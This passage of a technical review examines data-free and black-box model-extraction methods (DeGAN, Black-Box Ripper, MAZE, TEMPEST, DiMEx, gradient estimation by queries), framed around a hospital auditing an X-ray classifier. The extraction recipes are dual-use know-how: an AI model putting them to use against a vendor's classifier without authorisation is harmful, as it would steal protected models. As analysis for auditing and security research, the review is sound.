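The generator can ignore its latent vector and output 2.30 every time. Its error is then zero, and any other output would increase the error, since the target returns a probability of 0.88 for $x=1$ and 0.998 for $x=3$. An ordinary GAN's discriminator would learn to reject a repeated 2.30, but the frozen target keeps returning 0.99.

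Mode collapse is therefore the exact optimum of this objective, so better optimisation would not prevent it. The point the generator repeats may also lie far from most of the training data, as the previous section showed.

With several features, many different records can get a probability of exactly 0.99. A generator could spread its output over all of them, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so. Consistent with this, Patir and colleagues reported that the generated records covered less of the input space than those from hill climbing, and that a generator's output depended on its starting weights. They responded by training several generators for the same class. But if the output depends on the starting weights, the target model alone doesn't determine the generated data.

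How much collapse harms the surrogate depends on the problem. In the one-feature case it does no harm, because a decision tree trained on the points 2.30 and −2.30 would put its boundary halfway between them, at zero, which is where the target's boundary lies. With a two-feature target, $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, one generator could always emit $(4.60, 0)$ and the other $(-4.60, 0)$, and both would meet their goals exactly. The tree would separate these two points using $x_1$ alone. If the real features are independent and standard normal, this tree agrees with the target on every generated record but on only 75% of real ones.

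With 15 classes, a tree must place many more boundaries, and a collapsed generator gives it only one point per class. This may be why fidelity fell so sharply in the purchase experiment. The researchers' explanation is that more classes make the boundaries more complex, so the generator can't reach high confidence. In that case, the generator would have failed to find suitable records at all. The paper doesn't include the confidence scores that could show which explanation is right.

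Hill climbing avoids total collapse because every record has its own random starting point. In the one-feature example, a search that began at $x=1.5$ could stop immediately, while one that began at −3 would have to climb to 0.42, where confidence reaches 70%. The resulting records would be spread out, with a cluster near the threshold. They wouldn't follow the training distribution, since the random starting points are unrelated to it. *Explainability of black box deep learning models and bias detection* (Arora, 2021), a thesis that one of Patir's co-authors supervised, argues that randomly created records may not give a good surrogate. Arora trains a further classifier to guide the choice of records.

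### What the 70% filter removes

A generator that has reached its goal of 0.99 passes the 70% filter every time, so the filter can't detect collapse. It would, however, remove a good deal of real data. In the one-feature example, a record passes as class 1 only if $x$ exceeds 0.42. The share of class 1 that fails depends on how the class is distributed:

| Distribution of class 1 | Share of the class that the filter discards |
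|---|---|
| Mean 0.25, variance 0.25 | 64% |
| Mean 1, variance 1 | 28% |
| Mean 2, variance 2 | 13% |
| Mean 4, variance 4 | 4% |

As before, the classifier's answers can't tell the user which row applies.

The discarded records are also among the most useful. Class 1 has mean 1 and variance 1, so 16% of it lies below zero, where the classifier mislabels it, and another 12% lies between 0 and 0.42, where the classifier is correct but has low confidence. The hospital wants to know which patients the target misdiagnoses, but the data view for pneumonia would contain none of the pneumonia cases the target misses.

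Patir and colleagues chose 70% as a compromise. They expected a higher threshold to leave too narrow a range of records, and a lower one to admit records that carry no useful information about the target. Lowering the threshold would recover some borderline cases but would not make the generator produce them.

### Rewarding confidence and balance together

The usual repair uses one generator for all the classes and adds a reward for covering them evenly. It relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

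$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when the $K$ classes share it equally. For a batch of generated inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, let $p(x_i)$ be the target's probabilities for one input and $\bar p$ their average over the batch. The generator then minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p(x_i)\big) \;-\; \lambda\,H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

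where the positive constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is low when the target is confident about each input. The second rewards the generator for using every class equally often. Addepalli, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *DeGAN*, use both terms in this form and call them the entropy loss and the diversity loss.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, had used a close variant. They replaced the first term with a *one-hot loss*, $-\frac1n\sum_i \log \max_k p_k(x_i)$, which also falls as the target becomes more confident. They kept the batch entropy and added an activation loss, which rewards images that produce large values in the target's last layer of features. They reasoned that real images activate a trained network more strongly than noise does.

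Like Patir's group, Chen and colleagues presented their method as suitable for models whose weights might be unavailable. However, training their generator requires gradients through the target, and the activation loss also requires the target's internal features. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that data-free methods often depend on such white-box access.

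A generator can score perfectly on both entropy terms with very little variety. Suppose a target has ten classes, and a generator repeats the same ten images, one per class, each of which the target classifies with a probability of 1. The entropy of each output is then 0, the lowest possible value. The average of the ten outputs is 0.1 for every class, so its entropy is $\log 10$, the highest possible value. A generator that produced millions of different images could not score better. Patir's generators could already reach this optimum without the extra term, because having one generator for each class balances the classes.

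Researchers who evaluate generators had already run into this problem. The Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, is the exponential of the same two-part quantity, with an image classifier called Inception in place of the target:

$$\log \text{IS} = H(\bar p) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p(x_i)\big)$$

*Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) points out that a generator with a single good sample per class would maximise the Inception Score, because the score doesn't measure variety within a class. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) built a generator that exploited the score's formula. It cycled through Inception's 1,000 classes, each time adjusting the pixels of a random image until the classifier was confident. It scored 986 out of 1,000, while the best published generators scored around 10.

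Barratt and Sharma also worked through a case with one feature and two normally distributed classes. The highest-scoring generator outputs only plus and minus infinity, each half the time. Numbers drawn uniformly between −100 and 100 also score better than the true data, because most of them lie far from the boundary, where the classifier gives one class a probability near 1.

### Accurate copies from unrealistic images

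Given how little the objective demands, the method of Chen and colleagues worked surprisingly well. Their main test of the separate terms used MNIST. The target was 98.91% accurate, and a substitute half its width reached 98.65% when trained on the real digits. With artificial images, the accuracy of the substitute depended heavily on which terms the generator used:

| Terms used to train the generator | Accuracy of the substitute |
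|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| One-hot loss | 78.77% |
| Batch entropy | 88.14% |
| Activation loss | 15.95% |
| One-hot and activation losses | 42.07% |
| Activation loss and batch entropy | 95.53% |
| One-hot loss and batch entropy | 97.25% |
| All three | 98.20% |

Training the generator for confidence alone was worse than not training it at all. The researchers attribute this to an uneven mix of classes, which the batch entropy corrects.

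Ten fixed images are unlikely to have produced an accuracy of 97%, so the generator must have produced more variety than its objective required. One likely reason is that the training program updates the generator and the substitute in turn, so the substitute learns from images made at every stage of the generator's training, including those made long before the generator could settle on a few images. On CIFAR-10, a substitute trained this way was 92.22% accurate, against 94.34% for one distilled with the real photographs and 95.58% for the target.

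Chen and colleagues took these results as evidence that the generator had come close to the distribution of the training data. They also averaged the generated images for each digit and found that these averages resembled those of the real digits. However, the averages don't show how much the generated images varied, since a generator that produced the same 7 ten thousand times would also have an average that looked like a 7.

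Later work gives a stronger reason for doubt. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several data-free methods on CIFAR-10, using a target that was 92.25% accurate. The substitutes were slightly more accurate than the target, at 92.27% to 92.70%. Yet the generated images had Inception Scores between 1.52 and 1.88, where 1 is the minimum, and Fréchet Inception Distances between 288 and 352, where lower is better. By comparison, Barratt and Sharma had measured Inception Scores between 9.7 and 11.2 for the real CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on the version of the Inception network, and the images of Grathwohl and colleagues had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.4.

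These measures have flaws. Inception learned its classes from much larger photographs, and Barratt and Sharma warn against using the score on CIFAR-10. But a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact, so we can infer little from a substitute's accuracy about whether its training images resemble the target's.

Lyu and colleagues also found that image quality varied by class. Partway through training, one existing method produced images of birds and frogs with recognisable content, while its images of weaker classes were still close to abstract noise. They attribute this to the target, which is more accurate on some classes than on others and so guides the generator unevenly. The batch entropy can't correct this because it depends only on the target's probabilities. Replacing a realistic "cat" with a noisy one wouldn't change it if the target assigned both the same probabilities.

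*Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar pattern: its generated CIFAR-10 images were unsatisfactory, but its substitute was more accurate than those of competing methods. It attributes the collapse of the competitors' generators to inadequate optimisation. That may be right for methods with richer objectives, but when the objective contains only confidence and class balance, even a perfectly optimised generator can collapse.

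Addepalli and colleagues had already concluded in 2019 that a generator trained only on a classifier's outputs needed a further constraint, so they added a discriminator trained on proxy data.

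## Adding outside data or a pre-trained generator

As earlier examples showed, a classifier can be confident about noise, because it gives the same answer to a vast number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, which the classifier reduces to ten logits. If the classifier were a single linear layer, one could change the photograph in at least 3,062 independent directions without changing any logit. In a deep network, the set of images with the same logits is curved but generally just as large, and very few of those images look like photographs. Ordinary training doesn't train the classifier to separate those few from the rest, because the training data contains no noise images and the softmax always divides the full probability among the ten classes.

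Addepalli and colleagues made this many-to-one argument in 2019. They used proxy data to learn rules for what an image should look like, for example that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. They reasoned that images from related sources share the same low-level statistics even when they show different things. Writing the rules by hand would take knowledge of the training data that the user doesn't have, because the right rules differ between datasets.

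Their motivating example resembles the hospital's situation. An organisation trained a cancer classifier on CT scans from many regions but could not keep the scans. Years later, it wants a smaller version for a handheld device. One hospital can supply a month of scans, but these lack variety and may include no cancers. The experiments, however, used only small benchmark images.

### DeGAN

The resulting system, DeGAN (data-enriching GAN), combines a generator, a discriminator and the frozen target model. Each round of training has two steps:

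1. The discriminator learns to tell proxy images from generated ones, as in an ordinary GAN.
2. The generator produces a batch of images, which go to both the discriminator and the target. The training program then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator takes more of the images for proxy data, the target classifies each one more confidently, and the batch covers the target's classes more evenly.

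The generator minimises

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big] + \lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(p(G(z)))\big] - \lambda_d\,H(\bar p)$$

where the first term is the usual GAN loss and the other two are the entropy and diversity losses from the previous section. The gradients of these two pass through the target, so DeGAN needs white-box access. Addepalli and colleagues recommend a small $\lambda_e$, or even zero, when the proxy data is close to the training data, and a larger one when it is not.

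A simplified version shows how the proxy data and the target combine. Suppose the penalty for departing from the proxy data were the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions, and leave out the diversity loss. The best generator would then have the distribution

$$p_g(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{proxy}}(x)\; e^{-\lambda_e H(p(x))}$$

This is the proxy distribution, reweighted towards inputs that the target classifies confidently. For example, with $\lambda_e=5$, the one-feature classifier $\sigma(2x)$ used earlier, and proxy data in which $x=0$ and $x=2$ are equally common, the generator should produce $x=2$ about 20 times as often as $x=0$, because the target's output has an entropy of 0.09 at $x=2$ and 0.69 at $x=0$. The frequency of either value in the training data has no effect, because the formula doesn't include the training distribution.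 DeGAN's actual discriminator imposes a bounded penalty, so its generator can move further from the proxy data than the formula allows, but its loss has no term for the training distribution either.

### Moving the proxy data further away

The main experiment used a CIFAR-10 target that was 83.02% accurate. A substitute with half its capacity reached 81.78% when the researchers distilled it with the real photographs. They then replaced the photographs with several kinds of proxy data. For each kind, they tried feeding the proxy images directly to the target, training a plain GAN on them, and training DeGAN on them. The table gives the substitute's accuracy.

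| Proxy data | Proxy images themselves | Plain GAN | DeGAN | DeGAN minus plain GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 CIFAR-100 classes (none shared with CIFAR-10) | 74.58% | 66.24% | 80.55% | 14.3 points |
| 40 less related CIFAR-100 classes | 65.78% | 66.13% | 76.32% | 10.2 |
| 10 of those 40 (mean of five random draws) | 46.8% | 64.8% | 72.5% | 7.7 |
| 6 background classes, such as sea and cloud | 36.44% | 39.44% | 59.53% | 20.1 |
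| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.18% | 26.50% | 55.05% | 28.6 |
| Random noise | 11.63% | 10.09% | 23.26% | 13.2 |

The last column roughly measures how much the target classifier contributed by guiding the choice of images. It leaves out the training labels, which the target supplied in every column. With the 90 classes, guidance made good use of natural images, adding 14 points, and the substitute came within about a point of the one trained on real photographs. With house numbers, guidance added twice as much, but the substitute was far less accurate. Guidance also helped with noise, but the substitute still got three out of four test images wrong, because guidance can't make up for the absence of natural images.

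The column needs careful reading because the plain GAN is sometimes a poor baseline. On house numbers, the GAN's images did much worse than the raw images it was trained on. DeGAN beat those raw images by only 9.9 points, so some of its 28.6-point gain over the plain GAN may come from making up for the plain GAN's poor performance. The 90 classes contain 45,000 images and the six background classes only 3,000, so the drop between them reflects a smaller proxy set as well as a more distant one. DeGAN's results also depend on which classes are chosen, ranging from 67% to 77% across the five draws of ten classes.

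Guidance was especially useful when the target had more classes than the proxy data. For a CIFAR-100 target with CIFAR-10 as the proxy, the plain GAN gave 39.77% and DeGAN 65.25%, compared with 69.65% for the real data. The researchers attribute DeGAN's gain to the diversity loss.

Addepalli and colleagues also used generated images to stop a network forgetting 20 old classes while it learned 20 new ones. The final accuracy was 68.65%, against 65.03% when they used the new images directly as proxy data. In their table, a substitute trained using a generator that was itself trained on house numbers classified over half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. This result casts doubt on their conclusion that data which can replace the training set in several tasks is "truly representative" of it.

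### Searching a fixed generator

The hospital may not have the white-box access that DeGAN requires. Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, removed this requirement by training the generator on proxy images first and then searching among its outputs. The method works as follows:

1. Train a GAN on the proxy images and fix its weights.
2. Pick one of the target's classes, draw 30 random latent vectors, turn them into images, and query the target on each.
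3. Keep the ten vectors whose images come closest to a probability of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Copy them at random to make 20 more, and add random noise to the copies.
4. Repeat until the best image has a squared error below 0.02, or for at most ten rounds.
5. Train the substitute on the best images and the target's probabilities for them.

With ten classes, an error below 0.02 means the target is at least 87% confident. The search needs only the target's probabilities, because it compares images and never computes a gradient through the target. However, it may need a few hundred queries for each training image, and Bărbălău and colleagues deliberately set no query budget.

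They repeated DeGAN's CIFAR-10 experiments with a target that was 82.5% accurate. With 90 proxy classes, their substitute was slightly less accurate than DeGAN's (79.0% against 80.5%), and with 40 the two were equally accurate. Their substitute was 5.3 points more accurate with ten classes and 10.4 points more accurate with six, where it reached 69.9%. This is impressive for a method with less access to the target. However, they used newer GAN designs than DeGAN did, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search.

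Their other experiments are more informative because they compare the same generator with and without the search. One generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct images and is an alternative to a GAN.

| Target model | Proxy data and generator | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 94.2% accurate | CIFAR-10 photographs, VAE | 78.3% | 86.1% |
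| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 94.2% accurate | CIFAR-10 photographs, GAN | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Ten monkey species, 77.4% accurate | Cats and dogs, GAN | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| Ten monkey species, 77.4% accurate | Celebrity faces, GAN | 57.3% | 69.4% |

The classifiers reached most of their accuracy without the search. One trained on random images of celebrities, labelled with the target's probabilities for monkey species, classified monkeys correctly 57% of the time. The search added 12 points for faces and under 7 for cats and dogs, so the target's guidance again mattered more when the proxy data was less suitable.

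Restricting the generator to plausible images does not remove the many-to-one problem. In one search, the researchers started from a generated dog and looked for a bald uakari, a monkey with orange fur and a red face. The classifier labelled the final image a uakari with 99.98% confidence, but the researchers say it did not really resemble a monkey. The dog's snout had become a red patch. They link this to earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture.

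### A hundred real examples

Sometimes the user has a little of the real training data. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) trained a generator to find inputs on which the target and substitute disagree, a method the next section covers. Their extension, MAZE-PD (for partial data), adds 100 random examples from the training set, roughly 0.2% of it.

MAZE-PD uses a Wasserstein GAN, in which a network called the *critic* replaces the discriminator. The critic gives each image a score instead of a probability. Training raises its scores for real images and lowers them for generated ones, with a penalty that stops the scores changing too steeply between similar images. The difference between the two average scores then estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the generated images to turn their distribution into the real one. For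 a generated image $x$, with target probabilities $T(x)$ and substitute probabilities $C(x)$, the generator minimises

$$L_G = -D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big) - \lambda D(x)$$

The first term rewards disagreement and the second rewards a high score from $D$, the critic. Kariyappa and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10. Training the critic requires no queries because it uses only the real and generated images.

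With 30 million queries, the substitutes reached 97% to 100% of the target's accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 91% to 99% without the real examples. The larger effect was on the number of queries needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy:

| Target model | Without real examples | With 100 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Over 30 million | 2.5 million |
| House numbers | 1.25 million | 0.675 million |
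| Traffic signs | 30 million | 1.25 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million |

The first figure conflicts slightly with another table in the paper, where the basic method reaches 91% on clothing with exactly 30 million queries, but the overall saving is large either way. The paper also shows one image per benchmark from each generator. The images from MAZE-PD resemble a garment, a traffic sign, an 8 and a car, while those from the basic method have no distinct object in the foreground.

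Unlike proxy data, these 100 examples are a random sample of the target's own training set, so they carry information about $p(x)$. If the vendor gave the hospital 100 random X-rays, the staff could estimate the share of children in the collection to within about ten percentage points by counting. A GAN would not improve on this estimate, because its information about how common children are would come from the same 100 images. It could also miss any kind of image absent from the sample. A kind that makes up 1% of the collection has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 examples.

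### Published statistics for tables

Vendors are more likely to publish summary statistics than patient records. In *First to Possess His Statistics*, Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) tested whether such statistics could replace a generator for tabular data. Pixels all have the same known range, but age, income and blood pressure each have their own, so a user who generates tabular inputs from nothing without knowing these ranges may send the target meaningless values.

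Their method, TEMPEST, generates data without any training. For each numerical feature, it draws values from a normal distribution with the published mean and variance. If only the minimum and maximum are available, it draws values uniformly between them. The target labels the resulting records, and the substitute learns from them. Means and variances gave better results than minima and maxima on all four of the main datasets.

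With 500 queries (1,900 for arrhythmia), the results using means and variances were:

| Dataset | Features | Target accuracy | Substitute accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14 | 81.7% | 79.2% | 88.3% |
| Breast cancer | 32 | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Diabetes | 9 | 76.1% | 76.8% | 93.8% |
| Arrhythmia (16 classes) | 279 | 64.3% | 59.4% | 70.4% |

These figures are good for such a simple method, but the "published" statistics came from a held-out fifth of the same dataset. Tasumi and colleagues tried a more realistic version on diabetes. They found means and variances for five of the eight input features in the medical literature, all from patients with diabetes, and filled in the other three at random. Accuracy fell by about 15 points and fidelity by about 30. The researchers found it encouraging that the substitute identified every diabetic patient, but a model that labelled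 everyone diabetic would do the same.

The study doesn't directly test what a GAN would add, because its "data-free" comparison drew values at random between 0 and 1 without a GAN. These random values worked about as well as TEMPEST for income and diabetes, but much worse for arrhythmia, which has 279 features.

A GAN could in principle add the relationships between features, which TEMPEST loses by drawing each feature separately. For example, TEMPEST can give a small child the weight of a large adult. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, about 5% of TEMPEST's records would have one of them more than a standard deviation above its mean and the other more than a standard deviation below. Fewer than 1 in 100,000 real records would, if the features are jointly normal. The problem is far worse for images, where nearly all the content lies in relationships between pixels. On handwritten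 digits, TEMPEST needed 37,500 queries to reach an accuracy of 35.4%, and the image shown in the paper looks nothing like a digit.

However, a GAN can only learn these relationships from complete records. A generator trained on the target's outputs alone, like those of Patir and colleagues, has no more information about how weight varies with age than TEMPEST, because those outputs do not contain it. If the hospital has complete records from its own patients, a GAN could use them as proxy data, and the relationships it learned would be those found in that hospital's patients.

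Impossible records may do little harm when they are used to train a substitute. They still show how the target behaves across a wide range of inputs, and with nine features that seems to be enough. They are a bigger problem for a surrogate such as a small decision tree, which may use some of its few branches on patients who could not exist.

### Diffusion models in place of GANs

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly replaced the GAN with a diffusion model pre-trained on a very large collection of images. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Researchers usually choose Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image and can follow a text prompt. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also lists a 2024 method that combines the two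 approaches in a "denoising diffusion GAN".

Thesia and Suthar (2026) designed *DiMEx* to avoid what they call the cold start, in which an untrained GAN uses thousands of queries on noise before it produces anything useful. Their generator is Stable Diffusion with frozen weights, so they optimise only the latent vector. This vector has 16,384 values, so they search a much smaller space and use a random matrix to map each point to a full latent vector. After each batch of queries, a statistical model predicts where the target's answers will have high entropy, and they search there next. They generate more images by slightly varying each latent vector. The search therefore favours inputs near the boundaries between classes, whereas DeGAN and Black-Box Ripper favour inputs that the target classifies confidently.

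The table compares the fidelity of their substitutes with that of Truong and colleagues' GAN-based method, for targets that return hard labels.

| Target model | 2,000 queries: GAN / DiMEx | 10,000 queries: GAN / DiMEx | 100,000 queries: GAN / DiMEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 35.6% / 52.1% | 75.2% / 81.5% | 94.1% / 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.1% / 41.5% | 62.3% / 68.9% | 85.2% / 83.1% |
| Traffic signs | 38.2% / 55.4% | 82.1% / 86.3% | 97.2% / 96.1% |
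| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 12.4% / 45.2% | 35.6% / 71.4% | 79.4% / 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0% / 20.0% | 18.0% / 45.0% | 40.0% / 59.4% |

A pre-trained generator has a clear advantage when queries are scarce. By 100,000 queries, the GAN has overtaken it on three of the five benchmarks, though DiMEx keeps a large lead on CIFAR-100. Thesia and Suthar acknowledge that older methods do better at high budgets with hard labels. They discuss no other weakness, and their table of each method's main limitation lists "None" for their own.

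The figures are best treated as provisional. The entropy of a hard label is always zero, so the search as described would have no signal to guide it in the hard-label experiments, and *DiMEx* doesn't explain how it worked there. The GAN results are also surprisingly good. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, measured the same GAN method at 10.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries, which is close to guessing, and Kariyappa and colleagues needed millions of queries for their results. The targets in *DiMEx* had been pre-trained on a large photograph collection, which may make them easier to copy, but the gap between the results is large.

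Shi and colleagues use a simpler procedure. They give Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name, generate 200,000 images for each benchmark, and shrink them to the right size. They first train the substitute on these images, using the class names as labels. They then send some of the images to the target, once each, and continue training the substitute on the target's outputs. The method requires the class names and a generator that can draw the classes.

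### What comes from the prior and what from the model

A generator's *prior* is the information about images it contains before any contact with the target. Shi and colleagues' experiments measure its contribution unusually well because they include a substitute built without queries. On CIFAR-10, that substitute was 80.6% accurate, compared with 87.86% after 200,000 hard-label queries and about 93% for the target. Guessing gives 10%, so roughly nine tenths of the substitute's improvement over guessing came before the first query. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 45.5% without queries and 60.5% with 150,000, so the prior's share was about three quarters.

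Another of their results supports the same point. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a substitute reached 73.6% accuracy after 30 queries, three per class. The target was 92.5% accurate, and thirty hard labels can't convey much about it.

The target's outputs help the substitute more when they are probabilities rather than hard labels. With 5,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 substitute reached 88.8% using probabilities and about 82% using hard labels, although one passage in the paper gives 87% for hard labels.

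The zero-query result shows how a fidelity score could mislead the hospital. Two models that are 80.6% and 93% accurate must agree on at least 73.6% of the test images, even if neither was built with any access to the other. A surrogate built with a pre-trained generator could therefore agree with the X-ray classifier on three quarters of patients without reproducing any of its mistakes.

The user holds no data in the method Thesia and Suthar call data-free, but the method still depends on outside data because Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous number of images. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) warns that images generated from prompts alone are likely to deviate from the target's training distribution. It uses the target to guide the diffusion model, partly by searching for an embedding (a numerical stand-in for a word in the prompt) that makes the images match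 the intended class as the target learned it. *PRISM* (2025) adds a guidance term to improve precision, meaning that the generated images fall within the real distribution, and uses more varied prompts to improve recall, meaning that they cover all of it.

Such guidance can bring the images closer to what the target recognises, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a pattern in the images comes from the target's training data or the generator's. Suppose the hospital generates realistic X-rays of pneumonia, the target labels them confidently, and nearly all of them show adults. The vendor's collection may have contained few children, or the generator's may have, and the target could give the same answers in both cases. Earlier methods avoided this problem because their images were too noisy to suggest conclusions about the patients.

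A general-purpose prior is also likely to be weakest on medical images. Thesia and Suthar give medical imaging as an example of a field without suitable public proxy data, but they tested their method on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday photographs, all of which are common on the web.

Comparing a generator's output with and without the target's guidance can help to separate the influence of the proxy data from that of the target. In one search, Bărbălău and colleagues used a generator trained on cats and dogs to look for a common squirrel monkey. The search ended with a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, which the target classified as a squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. The cat came from the proxy data, while the leaves and branches appeared as the search raised the target's confidence. The researchers could look at the photographs in the dataset and see that most of the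 squirrel monkeys are sitting in trees, so the leaves and branches correspond to something real.

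## Generators that look for disagreement between model and copy

Most of the methods so far reward a generator for the target's confidence, for realism, or for both. None of these rewards depends on what the substitute has already learned, so the generator can go on producing images that the substitute classifies correctly. Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues instead reward the size of the difference between the target's answers and the substitute's. For a target $T$, a substitute $S$, a generator $G$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures the difference, the objective is

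$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The generator produces a batch of images, and the training program adjusts the generator's weights to increase the loss.
2. The generator produces new images with its weights fixed. The target labels them, and the training program adjusts the substitute to reduce the loss.

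Truong's group ran the second step five times for every run of the first.

This objective removes the simplest kind of mode collapse. The one-feature generator described earlier could output 2.30 indefinitely because the frozen target kept returning 0.99. Under the new objective, the reward at 2.30 drops to zero once the substitute matches the target there, so the generator has to output other values to get a reward.

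Disagreement between the target and the substitute may return if the substitute forgets what it learned. Kariyappa's group therefore stored every queried image with the target's output and retrained the substitute on ten stored batches per round, a technique called *experience replay*. This requires no further queries and improved the substitute's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

Truong and colleagues remark that their generator "chases a moving target". A GAN's training ideally leads its generator towards the data distribution, but even a perfect run of their method would not, because a perfect substitute would agree with the target model on every input. The loss would then be zero for any image, and every generator would be equally good.

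### Estimating the gradient from queries

Updating the substitute requires only the target's answers, because these don't depend on the substitute's weights. To update the generator, we also need the target's gradient with respect to the generated image, which black-box access doesn't provide.

Both groups estimated it with *forward differences*. The program queries the target on an image $x$, moves the image a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, and queries the target again. If the loss rises from 0.500 to 0.502 over a step of 0.001, the slope in that direction is 2. With $m$ random directions and $d$ pixel values, the estimate is

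$$\hat\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

The generator has millions of weights, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so both groups estimated the gradient with respect to the image. They then backpropagated this estimate through the generator, whose weights they knew.

Truong's main experiments estimated the gradient from a single random direction. In 3,072 dimensions, such a direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.014, but the sign of the measured slope shows which way along it the loss increases. When this sign was reversed at random half the time, the CIFAR-10 substitute never exceeded 20% accuracy. So the generator can learn from very poor gradient estimates as long as they point in a direction that increases the loss.

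More directions give a better estimate but use more queries. With $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ substitute steps per round, the share of queries that trains the substitute is

$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S+(m+1)\,n_G}$$

With one generator step and five substitute steps, a single direction gives $5/7$, or 71%, and ten directions give $5/16$, or 31%. Truong and colleagues reported how many queries each setting needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multiplying these query counts by $r$ gives the last column.

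| Directions | Share that trains the substitute | Queries to reach 85% | Of which trained the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.0 million | 7.2 million |
| 3 | 56% | 10.0 million | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 45% | 16.3 million | 7.4 million |
| 8 | 36% | 13.8 million | 4.9 million |
| 10 | 31% | 20.0 million | 6.3 million |

The last column shows no clear trend, so better gradients did not reliably reduce the number of images the substitute needed. The irregular order also suggests a lot of random variation between runs.

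Kariyappa's group measured the effect of gradient estimation more directly by repeating its experiments with exact, white-box gradients. The substitutes improved by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets, and the difference was negligible at 30 million queries. An attacker with only black-box access therefore needs many extra queries, but with enough of them can reach nearly the same accuracy.

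### Why the loss matters

Kariyappa and colleagues measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. Truong and colleagues used the L1 distance between the two models' logits, $\sum_i |v_i-s_i|$, where $v_i$ is the target's logit for class $i$ and $s_i$ the substitute's. In otherwise identical runs on CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 88.1% accuracy with the L1 loss and 76.7% with the KL divergence. On images of house numbers, it reached 95.2% with the L1 loss and 84.7% with the KL divergence.

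They attribute this to vanishing gradients. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the target's and substitute's probabilities, and let $\delta_i = p_i/q_i - 1$ be the relative difference between them. When the models are close, the gradients with respect to the image are

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} \approx \sum_i \delta_i\,(\nabla_x p_i-\nabla_x q_i), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{1} = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(v_i-s_i)\,(\nabla_x v_i-\nabla_x s_i)$$

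The gradients of the KL and L1 losses both contain a difference between the two models' gradients, which shrinks as the substitute improves. In the KL gradient, this difference is multiplied by $\delta_i$, which also shrinks, while in the L1 gradient the multiplier is always 1 or −1.

The one-feature classifier shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the target's logits are $x$ and $-x$, and the substitute's are $0.9x$ and $-0.9x$. At $x=1$, the slope of the L1 loss is 0.2 and that of the KL divergence is about 0.0012. If the substitute improves to $0.95x$ and $-0.95x$, the L1 slope halves to 0.1, but the KL slope falls to about a quarter of its previous value, 0.0003. Truong's group could not prove the general claim without further assumptions, but the gradient sizes they measured on CIFAR-10 were consistent with it.

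The two losses also favour different inputs. In this example, the KL divergence is largest near $x=1.2$, where the target is about 92% confident. The L1 loss is $0.2|x|$, so the generator increases it by moving as far from the boundary as the permitted inputs allow. A large difference between logits therefore need not indicate a nearby boundary, nor need it indicate a mistake, since the two models give every input the same label.

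The L1 loss is computed on logits, but a black-box target returns probabilities, which determine the logits only up to an added constant that can differ between images. Truong and colleagues took the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracted their mean over the classes. This recovers the true logits if they average to zero, and in three trained networks their mean was within 0.00002 of zero.

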